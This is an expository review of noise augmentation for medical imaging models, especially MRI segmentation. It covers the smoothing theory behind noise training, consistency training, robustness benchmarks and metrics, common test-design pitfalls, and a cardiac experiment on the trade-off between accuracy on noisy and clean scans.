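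Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that is large for confident wrong answers, and Bishop derived a similar penalty for it. If the network computes a probability f from a raw score a, the penalty is ½σ² × f(1 − f) × |∇a|². The factor f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5, so noise smooths the model most where it is undecided. nnU-Net trains on the average of cross-entropy and a Dice-based loss, and Bishop's result covers only the cross-entropy half.

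The penalty is proportional to σ², and adding noise to only a fraction p of the images multiplies the average penalty by p. With the nnU-Net defaults, p is 0.15 and the average σ² is 0.05, which gives 0.0075. Adding noise of σ ≈ 0.09 to every patch would produce the same penalty. The nnU-Net recipe has a benefit beyond smoothing, though, because it also trains the network on very noisy images, which a network trained only at σ ≈ 0.09 never sees.

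### Where the smoothing argument breaks down

The expansion holds only if the network's response is nearly linear over the width of the noise. For example, if an output runs from 0 to 1 and rises at a rate of 2.5 per unit of brightness at its midpoint of 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.09 × 6.25, or 0.56, for σ = 0.3. But the output cannot move more than 0.5 from its midpoint, so the true extra loss cannot exceed 0.5², or 0.25. Strong noise can still help because the network trains on strongly degraded images, but the benefit is no longer a simple smoothness penalty.

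Rician noise does not average to zero. In a region with no signal, it raises the average brightness by 1.25σ, as the previous section explained. The model that averages 100 pixels cannot remove this shift, because all 100 pixels shift upwards together. At σ = 0.3 its output rises by about 0.38, which adds 0.14 to the squared error if the model was right on the clean image, compared with 0.0009 for zero-mean noise. A network trained with Gaussian noise could therefore learn to average well and still misread dark regions of a real MRI scan. Training with Rician noise lets the network learn to account for the shift as well.

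### Is the label still true?

Noise augmentation assumes that the label is still correct for the noisy image. In one sense this is easier to justify for noise than for rotation, because noise doesn't move anything. If a developer rotates a scan, the outline of the organ has to rotate too. But noise can hide the finding, and then the label no longer matches what the image shows.

Consider a small lesion of n pixels that is brighter than its surroundings by c. A reader who knows exactly where to look can do no better than average the lesion's pixels, which reduces the noise by a factor of √n. The visibility of the lesion is then

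d = c√n / σ

The detectability d of a lesion is its contrast times the square root of its pixel count, divided by the noise level σ. A lesion of 3 by 3 pixels with a contrast of 0.3 has a d of 9 at σ = 0.1 and is obvious. At σ = 0.3, d is 3 and the best possible AUROC for detecting the lesion is 0.98. At σ = 0.9, d is 1 and the best possible AUROC is 0.76. A real model does worse because it also has to search for the lesion. An organ of 10,000 pixels with the same contrast has a d of 33 even at σ = 0.9, so its label remains valid. The smallest finding that matters should therefore set the upper end of the noise range.

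A model can't learn to find lesions that the noise hides completely. By Bishop's result, the best output for an image is the average label of all images that look like it. If a fifth of the training scans contain a lesion and the noise hides every one, the best output for any noisy scan is 0.2. That probability is correct, but it is the same for scans with and without a lesion. A segmentation model has the same problem at each pixel. If nine lesion pixels could lie anywhere in a region of 900, the best estimate is 1% everywhere, and the model draws no outline.

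With only a few hundred training scans, the network may recognise each patient's anatomy and memorise the label, which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything useful for new patients. If noise is added to diseased scans more often than to healthy ones, for example while making extra copies of scans showing a rare disease, the network can also learn that noise is a sign of disease.

### Consistency training

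Consistency training uses noisy copies in another way. The network processes a clean image and a noisy copy of it, and the training program penalises the difference between the two outputs:

total loss = loss against the labels + λ × difference between f(x) and f(x + ε)

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The label loss is still needed, because a network could minimize the penalty by giving the same output for every image. But the penalty needs no labels, so the developer can also train on unlabelled scans.

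A squared consistency penalty is closely related to Bishop's result. For small noise, f(x + ε) − f(x) is roughly the slope times ε, so the average of its square is about σ²|∇f|². The penalty therefore gives the same smoothing term directly, without the curvature term that Bishop had to show could be dropped.

Two methods from 2021 applied consistency training to MRI reconstruction, where the "label" is a fully sampled scan. Few such scans exist because they take so long to acquire. In Noise2Recon, the network reconstructs an undersampled scan twice, once as recorded and once with complex Gaussian noise added to the recorded k-space points. The reconstruction without added noise is the target for the other. The noise level ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 relative to each scan's brightness, and λ was 0.1.

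Desai and colleagues trained Noise2Recon on one fully sampled knee scan and 13 scans undersampled at R = 12. On test scans with simulated noise of 0.4, it reached an SSIM of 0.852, compared with 0.748 for a network trained with plain noise augmentation on the single full scan. That comparison favours Noise2Recon because it had 13 more scans to learn from. A stronger baseline, plain augmentation on 14 full scans, matched Noise2Recon's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 35.7 decibels but reached an SSIM of only 0.803. Noise2Recon's main advantage was that it needed one full scan instead of 14.

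The size of the gain also depends on the network. When trained with one full scan, Noise2Recon beat plain augmentation on clean scans by 0.085 SSIM using a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network. The gain was only 0.016 using an "unrolled" network, which has the physics of the scanner built into its layers.

*VORTEX* (Desai, Gunel and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to simulated patient motion, flips and rotations. The team tested VORTEX on the same knee dataset at R = 16, with one full scan and five undersampled ones. The table gives the average results for the three test patients. "Noisy" means simulated noise of 0.4.

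| Training | SSIM, clean | PSNR, clean | SSIM, noisy | PSNR, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.798 | 35.8 | 0.807 | 32.2 |
| Flips, rotations and stretching (MRAugment) | 0.811 | 36.2 | 0.742 | 30.8 |
| Plain noise augmentation | 0.805 | 35.8 | 0.745 | 33.5 |
| Consistency training with noise | 0.882 | 36.4 | 0.830 | 34.0 |

On noisy scans, plain noise augmentation raised PSNR by 1.3 decibels but lowered SSIM. Blurring can explain both changes because it removes fine detail along with noise, and Noise2Recon did report blurrier images from networks trained this way. Consistency training improved both measures. MRAugment, which keeps the noise statistics unchanged, did worse on noisy scans than no augmentation, which would be expected if the noise in use differs from the noise in training.

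The consistency networks had other advantages. They used five extra scans that the plain networks could not use, and their training noise started mild and grew stronger. The test noise was all simulated and fell within the training range.

Both methods reconstruct images, so these results do not show how much a classifier or a segmentation model would gain. For those models, the penalty would compare the scores or outlines the network produces for the clean and noisy images. This would not help with lesions hidden by noise, because the network would be trained to match its own answer on the clean image. If the noise has erased the lesion, the network cannot learn that answer from the noisy copy, just as it could not learn the original label.

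## How is tolerance of low-quality scans measured?

A test of tolerance needs low-quality scans that the developers kept out of training, a reference for the correct answer, and a score. The choice of scans matters most, because a model can do well on scans with noise added by the same software used in training and still fail on a real fast scan.

### Which test scans prove the most?

The weakest test applies the noise simulator used in training to scans of patients the model has never seen. A good result shows that the training worked and that its effect carries over to new patients. It doesn't show whether the simulated noise resembles real scanner noise, because the training and test images share all of the simulator's flaws.

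Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, measured how much a test can overstate a model's tolerance when it uses the same kinds of defect as the training. They made degraded versions of 12 public image collections, including X-ray, CT and ultrasound, and tested a small classifier on them. Without augmentation, its average AUROC was 84.1 out of 100. Training on the same kinds of defect as in the test added 9.2 points. They then tested the classifier on groups of defects, such as noise, blur or colour changes, that were missing from its training. The gain fell to 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 points from RandAugment, a general-purpose method not designed for medical images.

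A fairer test of noise augmentation uses a different noise simulator from the one used in training. For example, a developer could train with independent noise in each pixel and test with the uneven, blotchy noise from the simulator that Xue and colleagues built. A good score would show that the model does not depend on one noise pattern, although both simulators could still omit some effect of real scanners. The choice of simulator can matter a great deal. On real accelerated heart scans, the average SNR in the blood was 13 before denoising. It rose to 70 with the network trained on the full simulation, but only to between 18 and 22 with networks trained on simplified versions. Blurring also raises SNR, so the higher values do not necessarily mean that the images were more accurate.

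Researchers can also simulate a fast MRI scan by deleting k-space lines from the raw data of a full scan and reconstructing the image from the rest. The noise is then real, including its amplification by the coils, and outlines drawn on the full scan still fit exactly. But because the data come from a long scan, they contain more motion than a real fast scan would. Operators also often change other settings that affect contrast when they run a fast scan, and this method doesn't reproduce those changes.

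Real pairs of good and poor scans from the same patients include all of these effects. For example, *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes* (2023) compares volumes measured on portable low-field scans with volumes from the same people's high-field scans. Such pairs are expensive to collect, and they cannot show which defect caused an error. The study reports correlations, but a correlation would be 1 even if the portable scans gave half the high-field volume for everyone.

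Without paired scans, researchers can keep all the data from one scanner out of training and use it for testing. *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI* describes seven models for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions, each trained without data from one of seven scanners and then tested on that scanner. The differences in image quality are real, but the patients differ too, so image quality may not fully explain a change in performance.

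A prospective trial is the strongest test. The hospital fixes the model, its cut-off and the scan protocol in advance and applies them to patients as they arrive, ideally assigning patients at random to the fast or the standard scan. Only a trial can show whether doctors notice the model's failures and whether diagnoses get worse. Trials are slow, and their results apply only to the protocol and software version tested. Simulated noise remains useful because researchers can change the noise while keeping everything else the same.

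### Performance against SNR

Many studies test a model at five "severity levels", but level 3 in one study may match level 5 in another. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) chose the levels in *ROOD-MRI* by looking at images and comparing them with what they had seen in multi-site studies. SNR is a better scale because it can be related to scan time and acceleration.

To draw the curve, a researcher adds noise of several strengths to each test scan, measures the SNR in the organ, and plots the Dice score against it. Wu, Hsu and colleagues, in *Influence of Rician Noise on Cardiac MR Image Segmentation using Deep Learning*, fit an S-shaped curve to such points:

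Dice = Dmax / (1 + exp(−k(SNR − S50)))

Dmax is the score the model approaches on good scans, S50 is the SNR at which the score has fallen to half of Dmax, and k sets how steeply it falls. SNR80 is the SNR at which Dice falls to 80% of Dmax. At that point the denominator is 1.25, so exp(−k(SNR − S50)) is 0.25, and

SNR80 = S50 + ln(4)/k ≈ S50 + 1.39/k

A model with a lower SNR80 keeps most of its own performance on noisier scans, but it can still score lower than another model on the same scans. Suppose model A has a Dmax of 0.90, an S50 of 3 and a k of 2, which gives an SNR80 of 3.7. Model B has a Dmax of 0.80, an S50 of 2.8 and the same k, which gives an SNR80 of 3.5. Model B looks more tolerant, but at an SNR of 3.5 model A has the higher Dice score, 0.66 against 0.64. Reporting the SNR at which each model falls below a fixed Dice score avoids this problem.

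The fit also needs scans noisy enough to make the model fail. If Dice is still high at the lowest SNR tested, S50 cannot be estimated from the data. Wu and colleagues set a lower limit of 1.5 on S50, based on the lowest SNR they simulated, and eight of their nine fits for noise-trained models gave exactly that value. The SNR80 values of those eight models therefore depend partly on the limit.

The SNR is easy to mismeasure. Wu and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the average brightness of the organ by 0.66 and dividing by the standard deviation of the empty background. The 0.66 corrects for the narrower spread of Rician noise where there is no signal. This method works if the noise is equally strong everywhere, but in an accelerated scan it can overestimate the SNR deep in the body, where the g-factor is often highest.

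A curve of scores against noise level shows sudden failures that an average hides. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, trained networks on simulated brain tumour scans without noise augmentation. The better network had a Dice score of 0.99 on clean scans, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.49, 0.19 and 0.09 at five increasing levels of Gaussian noise. The average over the five noise levels, 0.55, is close to only the middle score. Boone and colleagues found a similar collapse on real scans with added Rician noise. When they raised the noise from 0.16 to 0.32 of the image's brightness spread, the mean Dice score fell by at least half for the hippocampus, the ventricles and white matter lesions. Testing noise levels between those two would have shown where the failure starts.

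### Corruption-error scores

Researchers who compare many models on many defects usually want one number per model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, provided the standard recipe. They applied 15 kinds of defect, at five severities each, to ordinary photographs. For each kind of defect,

corruption error = model's error rates summed over the five severities / the same sum for a reference model

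The reference was AlexNet, an early image classifier. Dividing by its errors stops the hardest defects from dominating the average over all 15.

Suppose a model's error rates are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45%, which add up to 120, and the reference model's add up to 200. The corruption error is 120 / 200, or 60%. But the model may just be better on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images from each of its five error rates. If the clean errors are 5% for the model and 15% for the reference, the relative corruption error is (120 − 25) / (200 − 75), or 76%. It is higher because part of the model's apparent tolerance was ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks had much lower corruption errors than AlexNet, but their relative errors were no better.

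Di Salvo and colleagues adapted these scores to medical images, averaging the error across classes so that common classes do not dominate. Of the five networks they compared, VGG16 had the highest balanced accuracy on clean images, 80.5%, but its accuracy fell to 65.9% on degraded ones. The accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%.

Boone and colleagues use a score that doesn't need a reference model. It is a weighted average of the drop in Dice compared with clean scans. The weights shrink by a third with each step up in severity, so the mildest level counts about five times as much as the strongest. Noise was the most damaging of the 11 changes they tested, lowering a standard network's Dice by 0.38 for the hippocampus, 0.52 for the ventricles and 0.47 for white matter lesions. Augmentation helped a lot with the hippocampus and ventricles, but the lesion models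 remained fragile.

An average score across defects can also count the same ability several times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two defects as overlapping when networks that tolerate one also tend to tolerate the other. The chest X-ray part of MedMNIST-C has 13 defects, four of which are kinds of noise. If these four overlap, a model trained with noise gets credit for the same ability up to four times. Tests of noise augmentation should therefore report results for noise separately from those for blur and contrast.

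Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test defects and ask researchers who do to say so clearly. Noise augmentation cannot follow this rule literally, because it means training on the expected noise. Testing with a different simulator or with real scans serves the same purpose as the rule.

### Cut-offs, confidence and small lesions

A hospital sets a classifier's cut-off before using it on noisy scans, so a test of noise tolerance should use a fixed cut-off chosen on clean validation scans. The results should include both sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model flags) and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Sensitivity alone can mislead, because noise that raises all the scores makes the model flag more patients, both diseased and healthy.

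Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. In segmentation, this error can be misleadingly small because most pixels are easy background.

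Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal tested whether a network's uncertainty could warn of failed outlines, defined as those with a Dice score below 0.65. They ran the network 30 times per image, switching off random parts of it each time, and measured the uncertainty of the combined prediction. Under moderate noise, uncertainty separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.84. When they blanked out patches of the image instead, the AUROC was 0.29, so the network was usually more certain about failed outlines than successful ones. A warning system that works for noise may therefore not work for other defects.

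Results by lesion size are essential because noise hides small lesions first, as the detectability formula in the previous section implies. The overall Dice score may barely change when a model misses them. For example, if a patient has one lesion of 10,000 voxels and ten of 20 voxels each, a model that outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the other ten has a Dice score of 0.99 but finds only one lesion in 11. The multiple sclerosis evaluation therefore reports the share of lesions found and the share of detections that are correct alongside the Dice score.

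Boone and colleagues also measure the distance between the predicted and reference outlines. The distance is infinite if the model draws nothing, so they leave out empty predictions and report how often the model produces them. If they didn't report this, a model that draws nothing on the hardest scans would seem to improve.

A doctor can rate whether an outline is usable, which overlap and distance don't measure. In *Comparison of deep learning-based segmentation and registration using pre-treatment contours*, a radiation oncologist rated outlines for rectal cancer treatment from 1 (unusable) to 5 (use as is), without knowing which method had drawn them. The study's test with simulated Rician noise measured only accuracy.

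### Accuracy and stability

Tolerance can be measured by accuracy, which is agreement with a reference such as an expert's outline, or by stability, which is agreement with the model's own output on the clean scan. Researchers can measure stability on any archive because it needs no labels, but a model can be perfectly stable and still miss the same tumour on both the clean and the low-quality scan.

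Hendrycks and Dietterich measure stability by how often small changes to an image alter the predicted class. The share of predictions that change limits how far accuracy can move. Suppose a classifier gives the right yes-or-no answer on 92% of clean scans, and noise reverses 10% of its answers. If all the reversed answers had been correct, accuracy falls to 82%. If they include all 8% that were wrong and only 2% that were correct, accuracy rises to 98%.

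*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, from August 2026, measures how stable models' outputs are when scans degrade. The researchers took scans of 95 brain tumour patients from six Nigerian centres, with four MRI sequences per patient, and applied seven kinds of defect, each at five settings. They fed the resulting 13,300 degraded scans to five foundation models, which are large networks, trained without labels, that turn a scan into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. They then checked whether patients with similar embeddings on clean scans still had similar embeddings on degraded ones.

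3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the most stable. BrainIAC, trained only on brain MRI, was the least stable, and defects in k-space almost erased its original pattern of similarities. Rician noise strongly affected BrainIAC and BrainFM but had less effect on 3DINO and NeuroVFM. The models differ in design, training method and data, so the comparison does not show why some are more stable. In many cases the embeddings changed a great deal while their effective number of dimensions stayed nearly constant, so checking only that number would have missed the change.

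The researchers also ran TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines brain tissues and tumours, on the clean and degraded scans. They measured the Dice score between its two outputs, averaged over 18 structures. Ghosting (displaced copies of the anatomy) had the largest effect, with scores falling from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. Rician noise had the second-largest effect.

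The study notes that these scores do not measure accuracy. The original scans already had a lower SNR than comparable Western scans, so TumorSynth's outlines of them may contain errors, and changing those outlines could even improve them. The added noise was also fairly strong. For a tissue at half of full brightness, the SNR was about 7 at the mildest setting and 3 at the strongest, so the test cannot show at what point milder noise starts to affect the outlines.

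*MID* (2026) describes a way to estimate segmentation quality without expert outlines for the degraded scans. The method compares the degraded scans and the model's outlines with a reference set of clean scans and expert outlines. The researchers tested it on prostate MRI with simulated ghosting, Rician noise and motion. The score applies to a whole group of scans, so a hospital could use it to detect a drop in quality but not to identify a failed case.

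### Two recent benchmarks

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 40 kinds of defect for eight types of imaging. Twelve are general, such as Gaussian noise and blur, and 28 are specific to one type of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT. The researchers adjusted each defect until the image's structural similarity to the original fell within a set range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the strongest. This makes different defects comparable, but it does not relate them to scan time or radiation dose.

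One study tested two medical segmentation models, each adapted to new tasks in several ways, and measured the drop in overlap between the predicted and reference outlines (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either outline). The average drop was 0.025 when all the weights were retrained and 0.048 with LoRA, which needs less computation and trains small add-ons while leaving the original weights unchanged. Brain MRI had the smallest average drop of any dataset, at 0.019.

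A poor model can also show a small drop in score, so drops need to be reported alongside clean scores. On one eye-imaging task, a LoRA version lost only 0.001 under general defects and the fully retrained version lost 0.002. But their clean scores were 0.71 and 0.90, so the fully retrained model was far better on both clean and defective images.

Models that answer questions about images or locate findings were often less tolerant of low-quality images. MedGemma, adapted with LoRA, located findings correctly in 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of degraded ones. Gaussian noise was nearly the most harmful defect on this task and lowered accuracy by 32.6 points. In question answering without extra training, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but dropped 36.1 points on degraded ones, while the medical models dropped fewer than 8.

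*Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustMed-Bench, which covers only models that answer questions about images. Its main version has 1,500 samples from CT, MRI and X-ray. The image defects include low-dose noise, streaks from too few CT views, and aliasing, banding and motion in MRI. The benchmark also adds typing errors and irrelevant sentences to the questions.

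With too few CT views, accuracy on questions with fixed answers fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The percentages are consistent with a set of 280 questions. If so, GPT-5 mini had a net loss of four correct answers, which could be chance. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, also lost only 1.4 points on these questions, but its score for open-ended answers, based on word overlap with the reference, fell from 75 to 60. Xu and colleagues note that Lingshu-7B had trained on the dataset behind the benchmark, so its scores may partly reflect familiarity with the data. Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose models tested in both benchmarks.

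### Errors in the design of a test

A common mistake is to split a dataset by image instead of by patient. Neighbouring slices of a scan are nearly identical, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the network can rely on memorized features of the patient instead of the noisy image. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal avoided this by keeping all slices from each simulated patient in the same set.

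Slices from one patient are also not independent evidence. Their test set has 400 slices but only ten patients. If m is the number of slices per patient and ρ is the correlation between scores within a patient,

effective sample size = number of slices / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 40 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 slices are worth about 20 independent ones, so a confidence interval should come from resampling patients, not slices. The researcher draws patients at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many patients as the test set, then recalculates the difference in performance between the two models. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the test has not shown that either model is better.

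A faint lesion may be visible in one noisy copy of a scan but not in the next, so test results depend partly on chance. Researchers can reduce this effect by testing each scan with several random draws of noise and using the same draws for every model. Training is also random, so one run with augmentation and one without can differ by chance. Di Salvo and colleagues averaged three runs of each.

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same scans. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal report that averaging 30 predictions raised the Dice score under noise from 0.49 to 0.91, but the lower score comes from all 400 test slices and the higher one from 120 slices that contain tumour. On a slice without tumour, a single false pixel makes the Dice score zero, so part of the increase may come from the choice of slices.

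The reference can also show more than the model's input. An expert who outlines lesions on a 3-tesla scan will include some that are invisible on a portable scan of the same patient. Scoring the model's output on the portable scan against that outline correctly measures what the patient loses, but it penalizes the model for missing information the scanner never recorded. Simulated noise creates the same problem because the labels come from the clean scan.

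Asking a human reader to outline structures in the degraded image helps show whether a model misses something because the information is gone or because the model fails to use it. In an example from Boone and colleagues, a trained reader could still outline white matter lesions at a noise level of 0.80. Their model stopped marking any lesions on the same slice at less than half that level, even though the information was still there.

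## How much does noise training gain on noisy MRI, and what does it cost on clean scans?

Noise training can greatly improve a segmentation model's accuracy on very noisy MRI scans, but it sometimes lowers accuracy on clean ones. Wu and colleagues, whose curves of Dice score against SNR appeared in the previous section, measured both effects on heart scans. The newest references in their paper are from 2023, so this is an early experiment, but it is still useful because later MRI studies have mostly mixed noise with other augmentations.

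### The cardiac experiment

The team used the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC), a public collection of heart scans from 100 patients, taken at 1.5 or 3 tesla. Each patient has images of the heart at its fullest and at its most contracted, with reference outlines of the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle. The team worked with single slices, using 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

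The team compared three networks. U-Net is convolutional and builds its result from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SwinUnet is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to each other. TransUnet combines the two designs. The team trained each network four times, adding Rician noise to none, about 12%, about 30% or about 48% of the training images. They drew the noise level σ at random between 0.05 and 0.3.

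The table compares the fitted curves for no noise and 30% noise. "Best Dice" is the level the curve approaches on good scans, and SNR80 is the SNR at which Dice falls to 80% of that level. The last column is the Dice calculated from each fitted curve at an SNR of 2.

| Network | Noisy training images | Best Dice | SNR80 | Dice at SNR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | none | 0.839 | 4.83 | 0.04 |
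| U-Net | 30% | 0.797 | 1.83 | 0.71 |
| TransUnet | none | 0.861 | 2.67 | 0.23 |
| TransUnet | 30% | 0.811 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| SwinUnet | none | 0.864 | 4.18 | 0.04 |
| SwinUnet | 30% | 0.799 | 1.83 | 0.71 |

At an SNR of 2, U-Net and SwinUnet outlined almost nothing without noise training and reached a Dice of 0.71 with it. In the example images, the clean-trained TransUnet distorted the right ventricle at an SNR of 2.38 and missed it completely at 1.94, but the noise-trained version could still outline it at 1.94. Noise training lowered Dice on good scans by 0.042 to 0.065.

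### Where noise training starts to pay

The two curves for each network cross at some SNR. Below it the noise-trained model is better, and above it the clean-trained one is. For TransUnet, the noise-trained curve is already flat at 0.811 once the SNR reaches about 3, so the crossing is the point where the clean-trained curve drops to the same value:

0.861 / (1 + exp(−3.586 × (SNR − 2.283))) = 0.811

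The exponential must equal 0.861/0.811 − 1, or 0.062, so the SNR is 2.283 + 2.79/3.586, or about 3.1. The same calculation gives SNRs of 4.8 for SwinUnet and 5.8 for U-Net.

A hospital with a mixture of good and noisy scans also needs to know how many noisy ones justify the loss on the rest. If the average Dice score is what matters, noise training pays when

share of noisy scans > cost on good scans / (cost on good scans + gain on noisy scans)

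Noise training lowers TransUnet's score on clean scans by 0.050 and raises it by 0.54 on scans with an SNR of 2, so it improves the average score once these noisy scans make up about 8% of the total. That threshold rises to 19% at an SNR of 2.5 and 82% at an SNR of 3. For U-Net, which copes much worse without noise training, the threshold is 6% even at an SNR of 3, so the same scans can justify noise training for one network and not for another.

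Few of the original ACDC scans are likely to be that noisy. Their SNR averaged 103, with a standard deviation of 95, and the average scan would have to lose 97% of its SNR to reach TransUnet's crossing point. By the formula for fast scans, even eightfold acceleration with a g-factor of 4 divides the SNR by only 11, which leaves about 9. The accelerated heart scans that Xue and colleagues denoised had an average SNR of 13 in the blood, which is also above all three crossing points. The ACDC average may be inflated, because a few very clean scans can raise it and measuring SNR from the background can overestimate it inside the body. Even so, noise training would lower accuracy on most scans in this collection.

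A fitted curve also describes an average scan, and individual scans can behave differently. *Deep Learning Framework for Automated MRI Planimetry in Multiple Sclerosis* added Gaussian and Rician noise to brain scans and found that segmentation either worked well or failed completely, and that the noise level at which it failed differed between scans. If heart scans behave the same way, TransUnet's Dice score of 0.23 at an SNR of 2 could mean that about a quarter of the scans still get a good outline and the others get none. In the brain study, the average score began to fall once the SNR dropped below 15, a threshold several times higher than in Wu's experiment. A crossing point therefore applies only to one network, one task and one way of measuring SNR.

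### How far to trust the numbers

The gain in Wu's experiment is probably an upper estimate, because the same simulator produced the training noise and the test noise. The simulated noise was also equally strong everywhere, unlike the noise in a real accelerated scan.

The SNR80 values of the noise-trained models are less reliable than the crossing points because of the lower limit on S50 described in the previous section. S50 is stuck at that limit, 1.5, in eight of the nine fits, so SNR80 differs between those models only because some fitted curves rise more steeply than others. TransUnet's fall in SNR80 from 2.67 to 1.73 is therefore only a rough estimate of the gain. The limit hardly affects the crossing points, because the noise-trained curves are already flat there.

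The size of the loss of accuracy on clean scans is also uncertain. "Best Dice" is the height of a fitted plateau, which for a noise-trained model starts at an SNR of about 3. It averages over moderately noisy images as well as clean ones, so it may understate the model's score on clean scans alone. Wu and colleagues do report lower accuracy on the original images when more of the training images were noisy, so the loss is real. But they give a single fitted curve per setting, without error bars, so differences of 0.01 could be chance.

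### Is the cost inevitable?

Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise-trained networks saw too few clean images to fit them well, but their results don't strongly support this. Adding noise to 12% of the images lowered the best Dice by 0.030 for U-Net, 0.035 for TransUnet and 0.055 for SwinUnet. Raising the share to 48% lowered it by only another 0.011, 0.021 and 0.009. If a shortage of clean images were the cause, most of the loss should come at the higher shares of noisy images, since a network trained on 88% clean images has lost little clean data.

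In principle, a network that can tell noisy images from clean ones does not have to perform worse on clean scans. A newer study on the same heart collection suggests that whether this works in practice depends on the rest of the training. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) trained nnU-Net with several sets of augmentations and tested it on 50 ACDC scans, both as recorded and with 14 simulated changes, including Rician noise, ghosting, motion and rotation.

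nnU-Net's default mix has eight augmentations, one of which is Gaussian noise. The team also tried Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA), which changes the strength of a randomly chosen point in k-space and so adds a faint wave pattern to the image. White noise is a sum of such waves at all frequencies, which makes AFA a close relative of noise augmentation. MixUp, a third method, blends two training images and their outlines.

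| Augmentation | Dice on original scans | Dice on degraded scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.755 |
| AFA only | 0.866 | 0.801 |
| nnU-Net's default mix | 0.925 | 0.801 |
| Default mix + AFA | 0.920 | 0.850 |
| Default mix + AFA + MixUp | 0.921 | 0.862 |

Used alone, AFA lowered the score on the original scans by 0.025, a trade-off like the one Wu found. Added to the default mix, it lowered that score by only 0.005 and gained more on the degraded scans. On the team's prostate scans, AFA lowered the score by 0.003 alone and not at all with the default mix. One plausible explanation is that noise easily disrupts a network trained on few patients with no other augmentation, and that flips, rotations and contrast changes give the network enough variety to tolerate noise without losing accuracy.

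The default mix raised both scores by itself, but the study did not test it with only Gaussian noise removed, so the noise's share of the gain was not measured. Some of the gain on degraded scans came from rotations and contrast changes that were in both training and test. Rician noise still caused errors, although the default mix contains Gaussian noise. Part of AFA's gain may also come from training on nearly the same change as one of the test defects, radio-frequency spikes, which put a bright point into k-space.

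A spine study, *One Sequence to Segment Them All* (Molinier, Möller and colleagues, 2026), also found a small drop in accuracy. It added eight strong augmentations to nnU-Net, such as inverting the brightness or filtering the texture, so that a model trained on one type of scan would work on others. The average Dice score on the training type fell by 0.008. When the team then removed all of nnU-Net's default augmentations, including Gaussian noise, and kept the new ones, scores on the training type stayed at 0.90 for a model trained on MRI and 0.91 for one trained on CT. The default noise therefore did not measurably lower accuracy on ordinary scans, at least in a recipe with many other augmentations. The study did not test the effect of the default noise on noisy scans.

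Noise can help even on ordinary scans if the training images are synthetic. *A Contrast-Agnostic Method for Ultra-High Resolution Claustrum Segmentation* (2024) describes a model trained on synthetic images to outline the claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter deep in the brain. The researchers trained two versions that differed only in whether 95% of the images had Gaussian noise added. On real brain scans, the average quality-control score was 0.555 with noise and 0.490 without it, compared with 0.539 for manual outlines. Synthetic images without noise are smoother than real scans, so adding noise makes them more like ordinary scans. The comparison used one training run of each kind and did not separate good scans from noisy ones.

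### Less noise, milder noise or a different network

A smaller share of noisy training images is the obvious setting to try for a developer who wants most of the gain on noisy scans with a smaller loss on good ones. In Wu's experiment, training with 12% noisy images worked nearly as well on noisy scans as training with 48%. By the fitted curves, TransUnet's Dice score at an SNR of 2 was 0.76 with 12% and 0.78 with 48%, and its score on good scans was 0.021 higher with 12%. Wu and colleagues did not test any share between 0 and 12%.

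Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, did test that range, on small photographs of objects such as planes and cats. They added Gaussian noise to between 0 and 100% of the training images, at a σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and repeated every setting ten times. Adding noise to 5% of the training images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images, and 10% gave most of the benefit with little effect on clean images. Performance on clean images held up at a σ of 0.1 even when most of the training images were noisy, but at a σ of 0.5 it worsened as the noisy share grew.

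This experiment isolates the effect of noise training and reports results on both noisy and clean images, which the recent MRI studies above do not. But the photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the task is to name one large object rather than outline a small structure. The test noise also had the same strength as the training noise. The pattern fits the detectability argument from the section on training, though the exact percentages may not hold for MRI.

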